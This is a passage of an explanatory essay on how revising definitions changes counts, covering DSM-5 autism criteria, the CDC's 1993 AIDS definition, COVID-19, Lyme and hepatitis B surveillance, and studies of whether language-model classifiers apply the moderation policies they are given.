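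Frances and other critics replied that two weeks of sadness, bad sleep and poor appetite is what ordinary grief looks like, and that DSM-5 would turn mourners into patients. Some mourners are depressed, and the old rule delayed their diagnosis. Others are only grieving and may be labeled ill under the new rule. Deciding between the rules means estimating how many people fall into each group and how badly each mistake hurts them, and the age of the old rule doesn't help with either estimate.

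If Frances's DSM-IV team had treated stability as an absolute rule, it would have kept the 1987 definition of autism, along with the false positives that the field trial found.

DSM-5 changed the definition of autism again, merging autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and PDD-NOS into a single diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder, mainly because clinicians didn't apply the old labels consistently. Psychiatric News Alert's *Sites Differ in How They Diagnose Autism, Supporting Need for DSM Revisions* (2011) reported on a large study in which expert centres differed dramatically in how they assigned the three diagnoses. Volkmar and McPartland, who were critical of the new criteria, accept that in this study the clinic a child attended predicted a diagnosis of Asperger's better than the child's characteristics did. The printed definition had stayed the same since 1994, but each centre used its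 own in practice, and leaving the text alone would not have fixed that.

Some critics suspected that the revision was also meant to bring down the rising number of autism diagnoses. The work group responsible for it said in an APA statement, carried by Medical Xpress (2012), that it had never considered containing autism rates. It pointed out that the draft loosened one requirement. DSM-IV required delays before age three, whereas the new criteria allowed for difficulties that become obvious only when social demands grow. Susan Swedo, who chaired the group, also denied the charge at a conference, according to The Transmitter's *New report finds DSM-5 criteria unlikely to exclude many*. Catherine Lord, another member, told The Transmitter that the goal was better criteria for the same group of people.

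### Two forecasts for autism

Two studies from 2012 tested whether the draft would describe the same group, and their results differed by 30 percentage points. James McPartland, Fred Volkmar and colleagues at Yale compared symptom checklists from the DSM-IV field trial with the draft criteria. Only 60.6% of the people with an autism-related diagnosis met the new criteria. The share was 76% for autistic disorder, 28% for PDD-NOS and 25% for Asperger's.

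In *Application of DSM-5 Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder to Three Samples*, Huerta and colleagues (2012) used records of 4,453 children with autism-related diagnoses and 690 with other conditions, such as language disorders. They compared the draft DSM-5 criteria with answers from a long interview with each child's parents and found that 91% of the children with autism-related diagnoses met the criteria.

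The studies also disagreed about specificity, but in the opposite direction. The table applies their rates to an imaginary clinic with 1,000 children, half of whom have an autism-related diagnosis under DSM-IV. A "match" is a child who has such a diagnosis and also meets that row's criteria.

| Criteria and data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Matches | Other children who meet the criteria | Total |
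|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old PDD-NOS criteria, Huerta's parent interviews | 98% | 24% | 490 | 380 | 870 |
| DSM-5 draft, Huerta's parent interviews | 91% | 53% | 455 | 235 | 690 |
| DSM-5 draft, field trial checklists | 60.6% | 94.9% | 303 | 26 | 329 |

The last two rows use nearly the same written definition, yet one total is more than double the other. In Huerta's data, replacing the old PDD-NOS criteria with the draft lowers the total by 180. Switching from the interviews to the checklists lowers it by another 361. The way clinicians record symptoms could therefore matter more than the revision.

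The mix of diagnoses explains very little of the gap. About 72% of the autism-related diagnoses in Huerta's samples were autistic disorder, 22% were PDD-NOS and 6% were Asperger's. Applying the Yale rates to that mix gives a sensitivity of about 63%, only slightly above the Yale team's own figure. The difference appears within each diagnosis. In one of Huerta's samples, 94% of the children with Asperger's met the draft criteria, compared with 25% in the field trial data.

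The structure of the new definition offers a better explanation. It required all three listed kinds of social difficulty and at least two of four kinds of repetitive or restricted behavior. Only 11 combinations of symptoms qualify (6 + 4 + 1), compared with more than 2,000 under DSM-IV. Because all three social difficulties are required, a patient loses the diagnosis if even one goes unrecorded. Suppose a method detects each difficulty in 85% of the people who have it, independently of the others. It will detect all three in only 61% of the people who have all three, because 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61. If it detects each in 97%, it will detect all three in 91%. This toy calculation ignores the repetitive behaviors, but it shows how a modest difference between two instruments could produce a gap as large as the real one.

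The Yale team's checklist was built in the early 1990s to test older criteria, so it probably missed some of what the draft criteria required. Huerta's interview had 96 items, and any score above zero counted as a symptom, so each child had many chances to qualify.

Huerta's samples also made a high figure more likely. Nearly half of the children with autism-related diagnoses came from a genetic study that admitted families partly by scores from the same interview. In all three samples, clinicians had used the interview to make the original diagnosis. Huerta and colleagues acknowledge that the children they studied may represent extremes, with complicated cases in one sample and unusually clear ones in another. *Autism in DSM-5* adds that practitioners in ordinary clinics are unlikely to have had extensive training in such instruments.

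Small differences in wording mattered too. A Finnish team led by Mattila found that 46% of children with autism-related diagnoses met the criteria in a 2010 draft. With criteria closer to the later draft, the figure was about 96%. According to Huerta and colleagues, one change was to require "routines and/or rituals" instead of "routines and rituals". The Finnish team also added unusual sensory behaviors and dropped the requirement that symptoms begin before age three.

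All these forecasts favour the old definition because they measured the draft against DSM-IV diagnoses, labels that expert centres had applied inconsistently. A child who lost the diagnosis counted as a miss even if the original diagnosis had been wrong, so the figures can show how far the two definitions disagree but not which is better.

The final version of DSM-5 avoided part of the dispute by letting people with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis keep it, which protected their access to services. Volkmar and McPartland point out that this also left two systems in use at once, so two similar people could get different diagnoses depending on when a clinician first assessed them. Keeping the old diagnoses would also have hidden much of the effect on the total number of diagnoses, since a stricter rule for new patients would lower the count only gradually.

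In 2021 Lord and Volkmar, who had been on opposite sides, wrote with Nicole Rosen that over 90% of children with the old diagnoses met the new criteria, and that a new diagnosis, social communication disorder, probably covered the rest. The 90% figure rests partly on Huerta's forecast, but Huerta's data fit poorly with the second claim. Of the roughly 395 children whom the draft criteria missed, about 320 didn't have enough social and communication symptoms, so they probably wouldn't have qualified for the new diagnosis, which is based on those symptoms. That leaves at most 75 children whom it could clearly have covered.

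### The plan for a continuously updated manual

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the DSM's future, summarised in its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The committee behind them, led by the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo, suggests renaming the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and wants to update it without waiting for complete new editions. *The Future DSM* (2026), by the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in Psychiatric Times, describes a planned online manual that would change as evidence comes in, with regular rounds of proposals and published standards for reviewing them.

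Someone who accepts Frances's argument from 2009 would dislike much about this. Every round of revision would be another chance to add something like "or behaviors". The autism field trial for DSM-IV took a year, so testing of that kind would be hard to fit into a short cycle. Researchers would have less time to collect comparable data before the next change, and lawyers would have more versions to choose from. But published standards for review would answer one of his main complaints about DSM-5, its secrecy.

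Supporters of the plan could point to the same two words. In 2008, First and Frances asked for them to be removed in the next edition "if not sooner", but that edition was still five years away. With an online manual, the APA could have removed them within months. Small revisions are also easier to evaluate one at a time than hundreds of changes published in a single book.

Aftab cautions against treating the existing rules as a safe default, because some of them never had much evidence behind them. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, reportedly said that depression requires five symptoms because four seemed too few and six too many. The newer diagnosis of prolonged grief requires symptoms to last for 12 months, and the APA reportedly chose that limit partly to avoid a public backlash, although the research supported a shorter one. A high burden of proof for changing a threshold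 is easier to defend if the threshold had to meet a similar burden when it was adopted. Aftab wants the manual to disclose the evidence for each threshold.

A continuously updated manual would also need dated versions. Without them, a court or insurer reading "major depression, according to the DSM" in an old file could not tell which rule the clinician had used.

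## The case for changing definitions openly and counting both ways

Health authorities have changed definitions for decades while trying to keep their figures comparable. To count cases of a disease, an authority needs a *case definition*, a rule for which reports from doctors and laboratories qualify. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) writes these rules with the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists. They published a joint set in 1990. A 1985 survey had found that the states' own rules differed in important ways, as Krause, Brodhun and colleagues (2006) recount in *Reliability of case definitions for public health surveillance*.

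Epidemiologists expect to revise these rules as knowledge and tests improve. Revisions make figures harder to compare, which worried Frances, so epidemiologists date each version and measure how much of any jump in the figures comes from the new rule. *Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, a US government note on AIDS data, lists the expansions of the definition in 1985, 1987, 1993 and 1994, says where to find the text of each, and warns that the 1993 expansion caused "a temporary distortion".

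### AIDS in 1993

What a count measures can change even when its definition stays the same. Under the 1987 rule, people with HIV had AIDS once they developed one of 23 conditions, such as Pneumocystis pneumonia. But new drugs were delaying these conditions. *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition*, by Castro, Ward and colleagues, reports that the share of gay and bisexual men with AIDS who had this pneumonia fell from 62% in 1988 to 46% in 1990. An unchanged rule would therefore have counted a shrinking share of the people whose immune systems were failing.

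In November 1991 the CDC proposed expanding its definition of AIDS to include everyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood. HIV attacks these immune cells, and doctors were already using the count to decide on treatment.

Activists had been asking for a different change. According to *Litigating Risk*, the lawyer Terry McGovern sued the government in October 1990 on behalf of women who had been refused disability benefits and whose HIV-related illnesses weren't on the CDC's list. Hundreds of activists, including members of the AIDS group ACT UP, protested in Washington that day. *The consensus statement* reports that protesters in June 1991 wanted 13 more conditions on the list. By September 1992, when the CDC held an open meeting, a coalition that included ACT UP and the American Civil Liberties Union had settled on three: cervical cancer, pulmonary tuberculosis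 and recurrent bacterial pneumonia. The coalition argued that these diseases killed people long before their CD4 count fell to 200, according to *Coalition of Women's Groups Push for Expanded Definition of AIDS* (Associated Press, 1992). The CDC objected that otherwise healthy people also get them fairly often, but it then added all three, along with the CD4 threshold, from January 1, 1993.

The dispute was partly about money. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, explained in *The CDC's Case Definition of AIDS* (1992) that cities could qualify for federal funds once they had 2,000 documented cases. Since 1983, the Social Security Administration had also almost always paid disability benefits to people who met the CDC's definition. In December 1991 it announced its own criteria for HIV, so changing the CDC's definition no longer determined who got benefits.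 That made the definition easier to revise on scientific grounds, although city funding still depended on it.

Readers of the figures had plenty of warning. Castro and colleagues forecast that the new definition would raise the 1993 count by about 75%, and OTA predicted that the CDC would be unable to follow trends for the first few years. The rise was larger than forecast. The CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*, from March 1994, reports 103,500 cases for 1993, up 111% from 49,016. Of these, 55,432 qualified only through the additions to the definition. The CD4 count alone accounted for 91% of that group, and invasive cervical cancer for 151 people. The three conditions that activists had demanded therefore added little to the total, but they did affect who was counted. Women made up 26% of the people reported with one of those conditions,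 compared with 16% of all cases.

The remaining 48,068 cases met the old definition, 2% fewer than in 1992. The CDC warned against treating this as a precise recount, so the drop is not good evidence that the epidemic had stopped growing. The new definition had changed how people collected the evidence needed to apply the old one. A clinic could now report a patient based on a blood test, and might never report the pneumonia that followed.

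Later that year the agency tried a better method, using data on the progress of HIV to estimate when each person reported on a CD4 count alone would have developed one of the illnesses in the old definition. The median delay was 19 months. The agency then added these estimated cases to the observed ones and corrected for late reports. The CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* estimates that about 60,000 people developed an old-definition illness in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3%. The number fell by 1% among gay and bisexual men and rose by 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact.

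### COVID-19 in early 2020

The CDC had over a year to prepare, but China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 definition between January 15 and March 3, 2020, during the first wave of the epidemic.

The first version counted only patients who had a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a virus sample whose full genome closely matched the new coronavirus. The second accepted an ordinary PCR test, the fourth accepted links to other places with known cases, and the fifth let doctors in Hubei, Wuhan's province, diagnose pneumonia from a chest scan without testing for the virus.

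*Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much each change mattered. Its model assumed that infections grew exponentially, with a different growth rate after the lockdowns of January 23, and that each broader definition raised the share of infections that doctors counted. In the model, that share rose 7.1-fold from version 1 to version 2, 2.8-fold from version 2 to version 4, and 4.2-fold from version 4 to version 5. (Version 3 changed only how doctors graded severity.) Together, these changes raised the share more than 80-fold.

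Widening the definition of a case makes an epidemic seem to spread faster than it does. Reported cases are the number of infections multiplied by the share that doctors count. If infections grow by 8% a day, compounded continuously, they multiply by about 2.2 in ten days. If the share counted doubles over the same ten days, reported cases multiply by about 4.5, which looks like growth of 15% a day. Tsang and colleagues found the same two rates for Wuhan before the lockdown. When they ignored the changes of definition, cases grew by 15% a day and doubled every 4.5 days. When they allowed for the changes, the figures were 8% and 8.7 days. Allowing for the changes also lowered their estimate of how many people each patient infected, from between 2.8 and 3.5 to between 1.8 and 2.0 across the three regions they studied.

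They also estimated that China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by February 20, instead of 55,508, if it had used version 5 from the start and had enough tests. The range is wide, from 161,000 to 359,000. The condition about tests is important because laboratories were expanding at the same time as the definitions, and a sudden increase in testing would look much the same in the data. Some of the effect that the model attributes to the definitions may therefore be due to increased testing. Nobody could check by applying version 5 to patients from early January, because most of them had never been tested.

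The Commission didn't originally publish the first two versions, so anyone outside it who tried to calculate the speed of the epidemic in January could not have allowed for the change.

### Splitting a change in two

An AI system's operator usually still has last year's items, so it can measure directly what the CDC and Tsang's team had to estimate. Suppose a platform reports that it flagged 4.0% of messages as hate speech last year and 2.6% this year, and that it narrowed the definition in between. It takes a random sample of messages from each year and applies both definitions to both samples, using the same model and cutoff throughout.

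| | Last year's messages | This year's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| New definition | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The platform's public figures are the top left and bottom right cells. The other two exist only if somebody counts both ways.

Reading down a column shows what the definition did. On last year's messages, the new rule lowers the flagged share by 1.6 percentage points, and on this year's by 1.7. Reading across a row shows what happened to the content. The share rose by 0.3 points under the old rule and by 0.2 under the new one. There are thus two routes from 4.0% to 2.6%:

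definition first: 4.0 − 1.6 + 0.2 = 2.6

content first: 4.0 + 0.3 − 1.7 = 2.6

Neither order is more correct, so the usual compromise is to average the two results. The change in definition then accounts for −1.65 points and the change in content for +0.25, which add up to the reported fall of 1.4. Hateful messages became slightly more common, even though the chart showed a drop of about a third.

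The content effect is much harder to measure than the definition effect. With 10,000 messages from each year, chance alone would typically move the difference between 4.0% and 4.3% by about 0.28 points, nearly as much as the rise itself. With 100,000 from each year, the typical error shrinks to about 0.09 points. The definition effect is measured by applying two rules to the same messages, so it depends less on which messages happen to be sampled. If the new rule only removes flags, 10,000 messages are enough to measure the 1.6-point effect with a typical error of about 0.13 points. A small operator could therefore learn from a modest sample how much its edit changed the flag rate, and still not know whether its users had become more hateful.

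### Lyme disease with a cell missing

Real surveillance data rarely fill the whole table. In 2022 the CDC revised its definition of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, so that places with many cases could count them on laboratory evidence alone. The Canadian province of Nova Scotia made a similar change on January 1, 2023. Until then, a confirmed case required both a positive laboratory result and clinical evidence, which public health nurses had to collect from doctors.

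In *Changing case definition*, Nsitem, Cram and colleagues (2026) applied the new rule to stored laboratory results from earlier years. The new rule gave 4,238 confirmed cases for 2018 to 2022, compared with 1,745 under the old rule. The old counts fluctuated with no clear trend, whereas the new ones rose steadily.

Much of the gap probably comes from staffing. The two counts were close in 2019 but far apart by 2022, because the pandemic interrupted the nurses' follow-up work and it never fully recovered. The old definition stayed the same, but the province was applying it to a shrinking share of patients. The new rule also has flaws. Its antibody tests can't distinguish a current infection from one that ended years ago, and it leaves out people who have only the early rash, whom the old system counted as probable cases. A more sensitive test also arrived in April 2021, but the upward trend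 remained when the researchers adjusted for it.

They did not apply the old rule to 2023. Doctors no longer had to supply clinical evidence, so the records would probably have lacked the detail the old rule needed. The years can therefore be compared only under the new rule, without a check on whether the old rule would give a similar result.

Figures can also rise or fall sharply when the definition stays the same. Connecticut used the same Lyme definition from 1996 to 2007 but changed how it collected reports. Ertel, Nelson and Cartter (2012), in *Effect of Surveillance Method on Reported Characteristics of Lyme Disease*, found that cases rose by 49% in 1998, when the state began requiring all laboratories to report positive results, and fell by 70% in 2003, after the requirement ended. They think the method of collection was the main cause. A log of definitions would not include either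 change, so an AI operator would also need to log changes to what it scans, such as adding private messages or a new language.

### Hepatitis B, where the two routes disagree

Before 2015, Germany's published hepatitis B figures included only patients with symptoms and a positive laboratory result. Since then, a positive laboratory result has been enough. Local health offices had always reported every case with a positive result to the national institute, so cases can be counted under either definition. The figures in *Implications of a change in case definition and screening of asylum seekers* (von Laer, Diercke and colleagues, 2020) cover both definitions before and after the change, although the accepted laboratory tests also changed slightly.

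| | Yearly average, 2010–2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 736 | 683 |
| New definition | 1,855 | 3,466 |

Hepatitis B became 7% less common by the old definition and 87% more common by the new one. Averaging the two routes assigns 1,951 of the extra cases to the definition and 779 to a real increase in reports, but those figures don't show that the direction of the change depends on the definition.

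Its cause was a change in who was tested. About 890,000 asylum seekers came to Germany in 2015, many from countries where hepatitis B is more common, and several states screened them for it. Screening finds infected people who feel well, and language barriers made it harder to record symptoms. The whole increase consisted of reports with no information about symptoms, which the old rule excluded. An operator would see the same pattern if a new kind of abuse appeared that only its new definition covered. The operator should publish all four numbers, because this pattern would not be visible from the average alone.

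The new definition also took a long time to reach local offices, because each one needed a software update first. In 2015, offices sent 62% of the year's cases under the old definition, and in 2016 they still sent 18% that way. Between those years, the number of cases that met whichever definition the office was using rose 52%, from 1,982 to 3,006, while the number of cases sent fell by 11%. Someone who knew that the rule had changed on January 1, 2015 might reasonably have treated 2015 and 2016 as comparable, and would then have mistaken the effect of the software updates for an outbreak.

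Even people using the same written definition can apply it differently. In 2002 Krause and colleagues sent written case examples to Germany's health departments and asked them to classify each one by the national definitions. The departments and a few national epidemiologists made 7,870 classifications. They would have reported 90.0% of the cases that qualified for reporting, but only 76.6% of the cases they would have reported did qualify, and they chose exactly the right category 51.8% of the time. Some treated travel to a country with a disease as proof of contact with it, and others mistook background remarks in a definition for criteria.

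The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so everyday error rates are probably lower. They recommended replacing descriptions with checklists of yes-or-no criteria. The odds of classifying the clinical signs correctly were about three times as high with a checklist, but the advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for the disease in each example. Checklists are a sensible idea, but this test supports them only weakly. A larger problem is that readers may interpret a new rule in their own ways, in which case a before-and-after comparison measures their habits as well as the rule.

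### What software makes cheaper

An operator avoids several of these problems. If it runs one central system, it can switch every user to a new prompt at the same moment and store the version number with each flag. A gradual rollout would mix old and new definitions, as happened in Germany, but the version numbers would let the operator separate the two groups afterwards. Running a second definition on a sample takes little extra computing. The Bluesky researchers in effect counted both ways when they ran four versions of a policy on the same posts.

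An operator can also measure some of the software's inconsistency by running the unchanged definition twice on the same messages. If 0.5% of the labels differ, a similar share may change by chance when the operator swaps the rule. Health departments could do this only by asking busy nurses to classify the same patients again. However, a repeat run won't reveal a model that misapplies a rule the same way every time, and tests with a revised codebook for protest events suggest that following a new definition is a separate skill.

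Keeping the old items is harder. Users delete posts, and privacy rules may require an operator to delete messages too. The operator would need to set aside a random sample in advance, with permission to keep it, and save any information the next definition might depend on. For example, applying a rule that permits reclaimed slurs requires some information about the speaker. If last year's log holds only the text, the operator can't use it to count what the new rule would have flagged.

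The supplier may also replace the old model, and running last year's prompt on the new one doesn't reproduce last year's system. The operator can change the model and the definition on different dates and measure each change separately, unless the supplier retires the old model without much notice.

Like the DSM field trials, applying a new definition to old messages can't show how people will respond to the change. Applying the old definition to this year's messages has the same weakness, because people wrote them under the new definition and might have written something else if the old one had stayed.

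Human judgement still takes time. The table of flags shows how many messages each rule catches, but not how many it catches correctly. To compare precision, reviewers have to label a sample under both definitions. Someone then has to decide which definition better fits the purpose. In the AIDS case, the debate over that decision took the longest, and fourteen months passed between the CDC's proposal and the new rule. An operator would also need time to hear from the people its prompt affects.

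## Does the model apply the definition it is given?

Whether changing a definition's text changes what a model flags depends on the kind of model and the kind of edit. All three views about who should control definitions assume that it does.

### Classifiers that never receive the definition

Editing the definition doesn't change what a trained classifier flags until someone relabels the examples and retrains the model. If an organisation that tracks unrest decides that strikes no longer count as protests, it can update its website the same day, but its classifier will keep flagging them because it was trained on examples that labelled strikes as protests. Until the classifier is retrained, people who read the website will be misled about what it flags.

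Relabelling by hand is slow, and some developers use language models instead. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are an example. A language model receives a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, called a constitution, and writes many example conversations of both kinds. The developer then trains a classifier on those examples. To change the definition, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

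*SingGuard* (2026), from the AI security lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a similar process in more detail. For each type of risk, one model writes harmful requests and another writes harmless counterparts. A separate step then labels each example, and the developers keep only those whose label matches the intended one. They also edit the rules, for instance by adding an exemption, and relabel the same content under the edited rules, so an unsafe example can become safe. The full training set has about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 that include images.

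This lets an edit to the rules affect the flags in fewer steps, but the classifier learns the labelling models' interpretation of those rules. On data that people had labelled, Ant Group's labelling models collectively made the correct choice between safe and unsafe more than 90% of the time. The process discards examples that the models can't classify as either. This keeps unreliable labels out of the training data, but the discarded examples probably lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a change of definition matters most.

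SingGuard also receives the current rules with each item, so an operator can change them without retraining the model. In tests with changing rules, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. Giving a model the definition therefore helps, but doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

### The same texts under competing definitions

The most direct test of language models is *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, by Bogdan Mamaev, Qizhou Wang and two colleagues. They collected 25 definitions of six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism (rejecting mainstream climate science) and fake news. Three models, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts under each definition of a concept, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The models could include a text,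 exclude it, or call it indeterminate if it lacked a fact that the definition depends on, such as the size of a crowd.

A model might also change its labels just because a definition is worded differently. To measure this, the researchers reworded seven of the definitions twice each, keeping the rules the same.

Write y(u, d) for the label that a model gives text u under definition d. The disagreement between two definitions is the share of texts whose labels differ:

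disagreement(d, d′) = number of texts with y(u, d) ≠ y(u, d′) ÷ number of texts labelled under both

*Definition sensitivity* (unrelated to a classifier's sensitivity) is the average disagreement over all pairs of competing definitions of a concept. Protest has five definitions, which make ten pairs, and each of the other concepts has four, which make six. The *paraphrase floor* is the average disagreement over pairs of wordings of the same definition. If the two measures are about equal, swapping the definition has no more effect than rewording it, and the model is probably relying on an idea of the concept that it learned in training.

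The table gives the lowest and highest result among the three models.

| Concept | Definition sensitivity | Paraphrase floor |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

Definition sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor for every model and concept, so the definitions did affect the labels. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline texts about protests and assassinations, such as reports of strikes, small crowds and failed attacks, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism. Sensitivity would probably be lower on ordinary news for all three concepts.

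The share of hate speech labels that changed with the definition is low mainly because the models put almost none of the 600 texts in the category under any definition. An operator is likely to care more about the number of flags. Gemma flagged about 2 of the 600 texts under one definition and 17 under another, and Sonnet's count ranged from 4 to 20. These small counts are rough, but they show that changing a few percent of the labels can multiply the number of flags several times.

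For protest, each model labelled 3,249 texts under five definitions. The table shows the share that each model counted as protests.

| Definition | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive | 9.1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Mass Mobilization Protest Data | 11.4% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Armed Conflict Location and Event Data | 29.7% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2024 edition | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
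| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2021 edition | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

The share ranges from 5.5% to 72.0% across the table and varies twelvefold for Qwen alone. The definitions rank in the same order for all three models. The shares differ partly because the definitions set different minimum crowd sizes. Mass Mobilization requires at least 50 people, while the Armed Conflict project counts demonstrations of three or more. When about a dozen people gathered outside a high school to demand a school board member's resignation, all three models counted it as a protest under the Armed Conflict definition but excluded it under the Mass Mobilization definition, citing the 50-person minimum.

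News reports often leave out such details. Under the Time-Series Archive's definition, Gemma counted 9.1% of the texts as protests and called 63.2% indeterminate. Most moderation systems have to either flag an item or leave it alone, so the share counted as protests could be anywhere from 9% to 72%, depending on how the operator treats the indeterminate texts. The rule for indeterminate cases is therefore part of the definition, even if it is unwritten.

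### The nurses' picket

The Crowd Counting Consortium revised its rule for what counts as a protest between the 2021 and 2024 editions of its codebook. One of the texts describes dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike over staffing and pay. The 2021 edition counts this as a protest, but the 2024 edition excludes strikes and the picket lines that go with them. All three models included the text under the 2021 edition and excluded it under the 2024 edition, and each cited the exclusion of workers' pickets.

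Across all 3,249 texts, the new edition lowered the share counted as protests by 7.3 percentage points for Gemma, 8.5 for Qwen and 1.7 for Sonnet. Most of the labels that switched between include and exclude changed from include to exclude. Gemma switched 264 texts from include to exclude and 10 the other way, Qwen switched 284 and 8, and Sonnet switched 309 and 14.

Sonnet changed its label on a fifth of the texts, but the share it included fell by only 1.7 points, or about 55 texts. It moved a net 295 texts from include to exclude, which alone would have lowered the share by 9 points, so roughly 240 others must have moved from indeterminate to include. An auditor who compared only the totals might conclude that Sonnet had nearly ignored the revision.

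The effect of the new rule is also hard to separate from the effect of new wording. The two editions disagreed on 9.7% of the texts for Gemma, 13.0% for Qwen and 20.3% for Sonnet. These rates are only about 1.5 to 1.7 times the paraphrase floor, which the researchers measured on two other protest definitions. The new rule probably caused much of the difference, given the direction of the changes and the reasons the models gave, but an operator who saw only that 13% of labels had changed couldn't be sure of that.

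When asked about the protest and assassination definitions without any text to classify, each model answered at least 48 of 50 questions correctly. Applying the definitions was harder. Two assassination definitions were identical except that one counted only successful attacks, so every text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. But of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition, it included only 90.4% to 95.5% under the looser one, contradicting itself on the rest. An operator could run the same check without human labels whenever a new definition only adds a requirement to an old one.

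### Where the 61% comes from

The highest definition sensitivity in the experiment, 61.0% for Sonnet on fake news, is an artefact. The texts were single-sentence claims, while definitions such as one from the journal *Science* depend on facts about the news outlet, which a single sentence doesn't contain. Sonnet therefore labelled almost all the texts as excluded under one definition and as indeterminate under two others.

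Under the fourth definition, Sonnet's label depended on the batch. The researchers sent it the texts in twelve batches of up to 50. It labeled every text in eight batches "exclude" and every text in the other four "indeterminate". When the researchers reran one of those four batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude".

These blocks are enough to reproduce the published figure, which is the average disagreement across the six pairs of definitions. The labels under the definition that led Sonnet to exclude everything differ from those under both indeterminate definitions on every text, while the two indeterminate definitions give identical labels. The labels under the mixed definition differ from those under the excluding one on a third of the texts, and from those under each indeterminate one on two thirds. The six disagreement rates are therefore 100%, 100%, 0%, 33%,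 67% and 67%, which average about 61%. The 22.2% floor also comes from these blocks, since the four odd batches changed their label when the researchers reworded the mixed definition.

Without these labels, the highest definition sensitivity would be 53.7%, for Gemma on assassination. An operator that sends posts to a model in batches could have the same problem, which would look like a change of definition in the figures.

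### Deleting the rule that was broken

Even when a definition affects the labels, the model may not be flagging items for the reasons the definition gives. One way to check is to take a conversation that breaks only one rule in a policy, delete that rule, and see whether the model changes its label to "safe", which is now the correct answer.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this on three models. The general model Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply operators' policies, did so in only 36%. When the researchers removed the whole policy, the models called almost everything safe. DynaGuard's flags apparently depended on having a policy, but often not on whether that policy contained the relevant rule.

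Li and colleagues were introducing a rival model, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in DynaGuard. But ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss this weakness. In Feng, Ding and colleagues' *AdaGuard* (2026), DynaGuard-8B was right 80% of the time on DynaBench, a test built by DynaGuard's developers, and no other locally run model in the comparison did better. In a test like that, any rule a conversation breaks is in the policy, so a model can score well by noticing suspicious conversations without checking which rule makes them suspicious. If an operator removed a rule, such a model might keep enforcing it.

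Some models take a policy as input but barely use it. Feng and colleagues also gave the DynaBench policies to Qwen3Guard, which sorts content by a fixed list of harms. Its 8-billion-parameter version caught 6 of the 267 conversations that broke a rule, or about 2%. DynaBench is a hard test for such a model because it includes rules like "Never use emojis", which no list of harms would cover. Still, an operator could paste in a policy, get well-formed answers, and never notice that the policy had almost no effect.

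Retraining fixed much of this. Feng and colleagues retrained Qwen3Guard on 10,939 examples. Some examples changed only a rule, and others changed only the agent's behaviour. The retrained 8-billion-parameter model caught 75% of the violations in DynaBench. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, caught about as many, but its overall accuracy was only 51%, so it barely distinguished violations from acceptable conversations.

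A category's name can also keep a model from applying the definition it is given. Mamaev and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues (2026), who shuffled the names in a codebook so that they no longer matched their definitions. Every method scored below 0.20 on a version of F1. The models seem to have relied heavily on what the names usually mean. If an operator changes the definition of "hate speech" but keeps the name, the model may therefore apply something closer to the usual meaning.

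### One image under two policies

Images allow an even cleaner test, because the picture can stay the same while the policy changes. A policy for medical education might allow nudity that a family platform blocks. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 265 images and paired each with between seven and eight policies on average, for 2,000 questions in all. Nearly every image was acceptable under some policies and not under others.

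The measure of success is a *Policy Shift Score*. For each image and type of risk, it takes every pair of policies that call for opposite answers and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. The score is the share of correct pairs, averaged over all combinations of image and risk type. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores zero. Random guessing would score about 25% if only the yes-or-no answer counted.

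The table compares this score with F1, which treats each question separately. Both run from 0 to 100 here.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, a specialised safety model, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but got almost none of the pairs right. It can often recognise a risky image, but it rarely changes its answer when the policy changes. Newer general models may well do better than those in the table. The task is possible, since people who answered the questions without seeing the official labels were right 88% to 90% of the time.

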